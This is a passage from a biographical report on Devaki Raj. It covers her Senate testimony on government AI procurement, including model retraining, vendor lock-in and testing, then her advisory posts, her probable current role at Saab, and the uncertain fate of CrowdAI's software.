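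Raj spoke throughout as someone who sold AI to the government, and paid retraining would bring her company regular income. Her advice may still be right, since CrowdAI's wildfire model did need retraining. But an agency might still prefer to retrain the model itself or hire a cheaper company. It would then need rights to the model as well as the data, and Raj also asked for guidelines to protect companies' intellectual property. If the supplier keeps the rights to the model and has a contract for years of retraining, the agency may find it very hard to leave that supplier.

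Raj's call for testing was less obviously self-serving. She told the senators that companies trying to win contracts often promise capabilities that may not be possible, and that the government bears the loss when development fails. Stricter tests would hurt sellers who do this and would presumably help those with good models. They would also have helped CrowdAI's own customers, since the company published few accuracy figures.

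### Advisory posts and latest known position

Raj's main advisory post began in April 2023, before the sale, when the Interior Department appointed her to the National Geospatial Advisory Committee, which advises the federal government on maps and other location data. She was still listed as a member in mid-2024. She also served on the board of the Alliance for Commercial Technology in Government in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 she was a fellow of the International Strategy Forum, a program backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

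The June 2024 podcast is the last good evidence that Raj was at Saab, and what she has done since is less certain. AI Magazine's *Top100 Women 2026* (2026) ranks her 74th and still lists her as Saab's Chief Digital and AI Officer, but its short description mentions no project and could have come from an old biography. It also credits her with leading "Saab's digital and AI transformation," which sounds more like Adelsberg's job. There seems to be no report of her leaving, so she probably still had the post in early 2026, but a recent statement from Raj or Saab would be much better evidence.

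It is also unclear what happened to CrowdAI's software. Saab may have kept selling the platform, built parts of it into other products, or dropped it and given the engineers new work. In 2024 Saab set up Skapa, a small unit that develops new technology alongside the people who will use it, with Brasseur as general manager. CrowdAI's team would have fit naturally there, but his biography on a conference site, IDGA's *Michael Brasseur*, mentions neither CrowdAI nor Raj.
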